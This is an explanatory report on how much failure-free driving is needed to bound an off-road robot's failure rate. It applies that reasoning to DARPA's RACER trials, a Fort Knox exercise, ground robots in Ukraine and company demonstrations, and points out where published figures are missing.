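The earlier formula for the chance of not meeting a rare hazard also works for random failures. At an average of $\lambda$ failures per kilometre, the chance of driving $n$ kilometres without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run is

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below one per 100 km, a tester needs about 300 km without a failure. If one failure occurs, the required distance rises to about 474 km, and with two, to about 630 km.

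A robot has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it fails once per 300 km on average, it meets the target comfortably but has only a 37% chance of completing 300 km without a failure. At one failure per 1,000 km, the chance is 74%.

The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. If 30 of the 300 km were in tall grass, the tester has shown only that the robot fails there less than once per 10 km. Driving a 3 km loop 100 times also totals 300 km, but it tests the robot on the same ditches every lap.

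Changing the software weakens the claim as well. Suppose engineers retrain the network after 200 clean kilometres and drive another 100. Only the last 100 km tested the new version, which gives a bound of three failures per 100 km. They can run the earlier recordings through the new network to see whether it still finds the same hazards, but they can't observe what would have happened if the new version had chosen a different path.

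Staged tests can reduce the driving needed. If a robot encounters a dangerous log once per 10 km on average, and staged tests show that it detects at least 95% of such logs, it should hit one no more than about once per 200 km. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the staged logs match natural ones, and testers still have to measure the encounter rate on real terrain.

Most published field tests are far too short to establish low failure rates. The five courses in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* total just over 1.5 km, so even a test with no interventions would be consistent with a true rate as high as two per kilometre. Han and colleagues drove about 7 km with each of their two controllers. The simpler controller needed no interventions and the new one needed a single intervention, which puts the upper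 bounds on their intervention rates at about 0.43 and 0.68 per kilometre. A difference of one intervention could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that the simpler controller is safer.

### What RACER measured

RACER, short for Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency, is the largest test of off-road driving described here. DARPA gave competing research teams the same vehicles, sensors and computers, so that differences in performance would come mainly from their software. The program's original target for the first phase was an average of 18 km/h with no more than one intervention every 2 km.

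The first experiment took place in the California desert in 2022. The hardest problem there was identifying, classifying and avoiding obstacles at higher speeds, according to Army Recognition (2022). DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) covers the end of the first phase, and DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) describes the Texas experiment in late 2023.

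| Experiment | Runs | Total distance | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California desert, March–April 2022 | Over 40 | About 130 km | Just under 20 mph (9 m/s) |
| California desert, March 2023 | Over 55 | 396 km | About 25 mph (11 m/s) |
| Texas, late 2023 | Over 30 | Over 240 km | 30 mph (13 m/s) |

In March 2023 the vehicles covered their 396 km in 24.6 hours, an average of 16 km/h across all the teams and slightly below the original target. No one was on board, and a safety operator followed in another vehicle. Stuart Young, who managed the programme, said the teams had gone faster while interacting less with the vehicles during the runs. DARPA gives no number of interventions to support this. The target allowed one every 2 km, so the teams could have had almost 200 interventions and still met that part of it.

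The Texas experiment was a better test of perception because the two teams had never worked in the area or seen sensor data from it, and they had no practice before the official courses. The terrain included trees, bushes, rocks, creek crossings and obstructed ditches. DARPA reports that the vehicles completed over 150 miles with no one on board, and that night runs produced equivalent results.

Even if all 240 km had been free of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.2 per 100 km, not quite low enough to show a rate below one. The two teams also used different software, so each needs its own bound, which would be 2.5 per 100 km if each drove half the distance. DARPA let the teams improve their software on site, so some of the distance may have been driven with earlier versions. "Successfully completed" doesn't necessarily mean that nobody intervened, and DARPA publishes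 neither an intervention count nor a detection rate for ditches or logs.

The same announcement describes a tracked vehicle of about 11 tonnes that drove more than 30 miles in Texas. It was following a set route to test low-level control and collect data, so the distance shouldn't count as evidence about perception.

The nearest published figures come from a RACER team's own research, which Han and colleagues carried out at the University of Washington with DARPA funding. Their new controller needed one intervention in 7 km, which is within the original target. They cite another system that averaged four interventions in 1.6 km at about 3.2 m/s. The courses and definitions differ, so the two rates don't show how much the technology improved.

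### The claim of retraining in a day

DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026), published in January as the programme was ending, says that vehicles in the final tests of autumn 2025 navigated complex terrain without human intervention. It also reports Young's claim that engineers can now retrain a model in a day instead of weeks. It does not give distances, failure counts or accuracy before or after retraining.

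Fast retraining would help an engineer whose robot has just arrived in an unfamiliar forest. But a retrained network needs new tests, including at the old sites, because networks retrained on quarry and landfill images became less accurate on the images they had learned first. A 300 km road test at 5 m/s could take about as long as the retraining.

The words used for the vehicles also vary. In an October 2025 exercise, a RACER vehicle carried an explosive mine-clearing line charge over rough ground. Davis (2025) calls the vehicle semi-autonomous in an Army video, *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*. That may only mean that soldiers directed the mission while the vehicle steered itself, but neither account specifies how they divided the work.

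### The Fort Knox exercise

On 15 October 2026, four driverless RACER vehicles searched for simulated enemy targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky, according to OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*. The Army called it the first complete test of the system, from a satellite image to the ground. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes Jason Gregory, a DARPA adviser, as saying that the vehicles did all movement and detection autonomously. A person had to approve the simulated rocket strike.

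The exercise tested how well the vehicles could work together on a mission, and it provides much less evidence about how well they detect logs and ditches. The lead vehicle advanced along a track. According to OKDiario, operators set a route by marking a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles then read the ground with their own sensors. A person may therefore have ruled out the worst terrain before the drive began. The detections Gregory described were of possible targets, and a vehicle that recognises an enemy truck on a hillside could still miss a stump in front of its wheels.

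Neither account gives the length of the route or how many interventions and false stops there were. Tom's Hardware writes that the vehicles drive off-road at least as fast as any human could, whereas OKDiario says the programme's minimum goal is to match a human driver's speed. Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS* reports that researchers are still working on difficult terrain. DARPA planned another exercise for December, this time with soldiers.

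### Robots at work in Ukraine

Far more ground robots are working in Ukraine than took part in RACER. But in November 2026, David Roberts, who heads the British arm of the robot maker ARX Robotics, said most ground vehicles there were still under remote control, according to *Robot Tempur Otonom Dikembangkan*. They used autonomy for particular functions, such as following coordinates after losing the link to the operator. He expected that within one or two years there would be vehicles that need only a destination, but said no company had yet put them into service.

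RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) had already reported in April that autonomy mostly served specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions, rather than driving. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads the ground-robot department at Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation platform, had also told UNITED24 Media that the operator controls the vehicle remotely and makes the key decisions.

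Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January. This shows that the robots are useful, but not that their software recognises obstacles, because a person was watching for obstacles on most missions.

Losses are equally hard to interpret. According to The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield*, one battalion reported that its robots failed to reach wounded soldiers in four out of five attempts, but the article mentions only "complicating factors". *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions instead of 12 to 15, which a commander blames on drones and mines. An engineer can't learn anything about perception from such figures without knowing how many robots got stuck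 in a ditch or on a log before anyone attacked them.

Test results from one vehicle may not apply to another with a different ground clearance or camera height. Ukraine has about 550 ground robot models from 270 manufacturers, according to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*.

### Company demonstrations

Overland AI, a company that grew out of RACER research at the University of Washington, has shown its software driving a six-wheeled vehicle over rough ground with a heavy load. Chip.pl points out that the company didn't disclose the weight of the load or the length and location of the route. The company also didn't say whether a safety operator was standing by to take over. Without these details, readers can't calculate a failure rate or judge how difficult the drive was.

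A buyer would also need to know whether the software had already processed data from the route, how many attempts the company made, and whether the video shows all of them. For the mountain-bike robot described earlier, six successful runs were chosen from 79 field attempts. Someone who saw only those six would judge its reliability very differently from someone who saw all 79.

Trials run by outsiders reduce selection bias because the company doesn't choose the course. The European Land Robot Trial, which the German armed forces set up at NATO's suggestion, took place on 15–19 June 2026. A Diehl Defence vehicle won the Mule trial for the second year running, according to Shephard Media's *Uncrewed ground vehicles put to the test as NATO eyes autonomous shift* (2026). The win shows that the vehicle did better than the other entrants on that course, but a buyer who wants to know how often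 it would hit a hidden log still needs to know how many logs it met, how many it detected in time and how far it drove.
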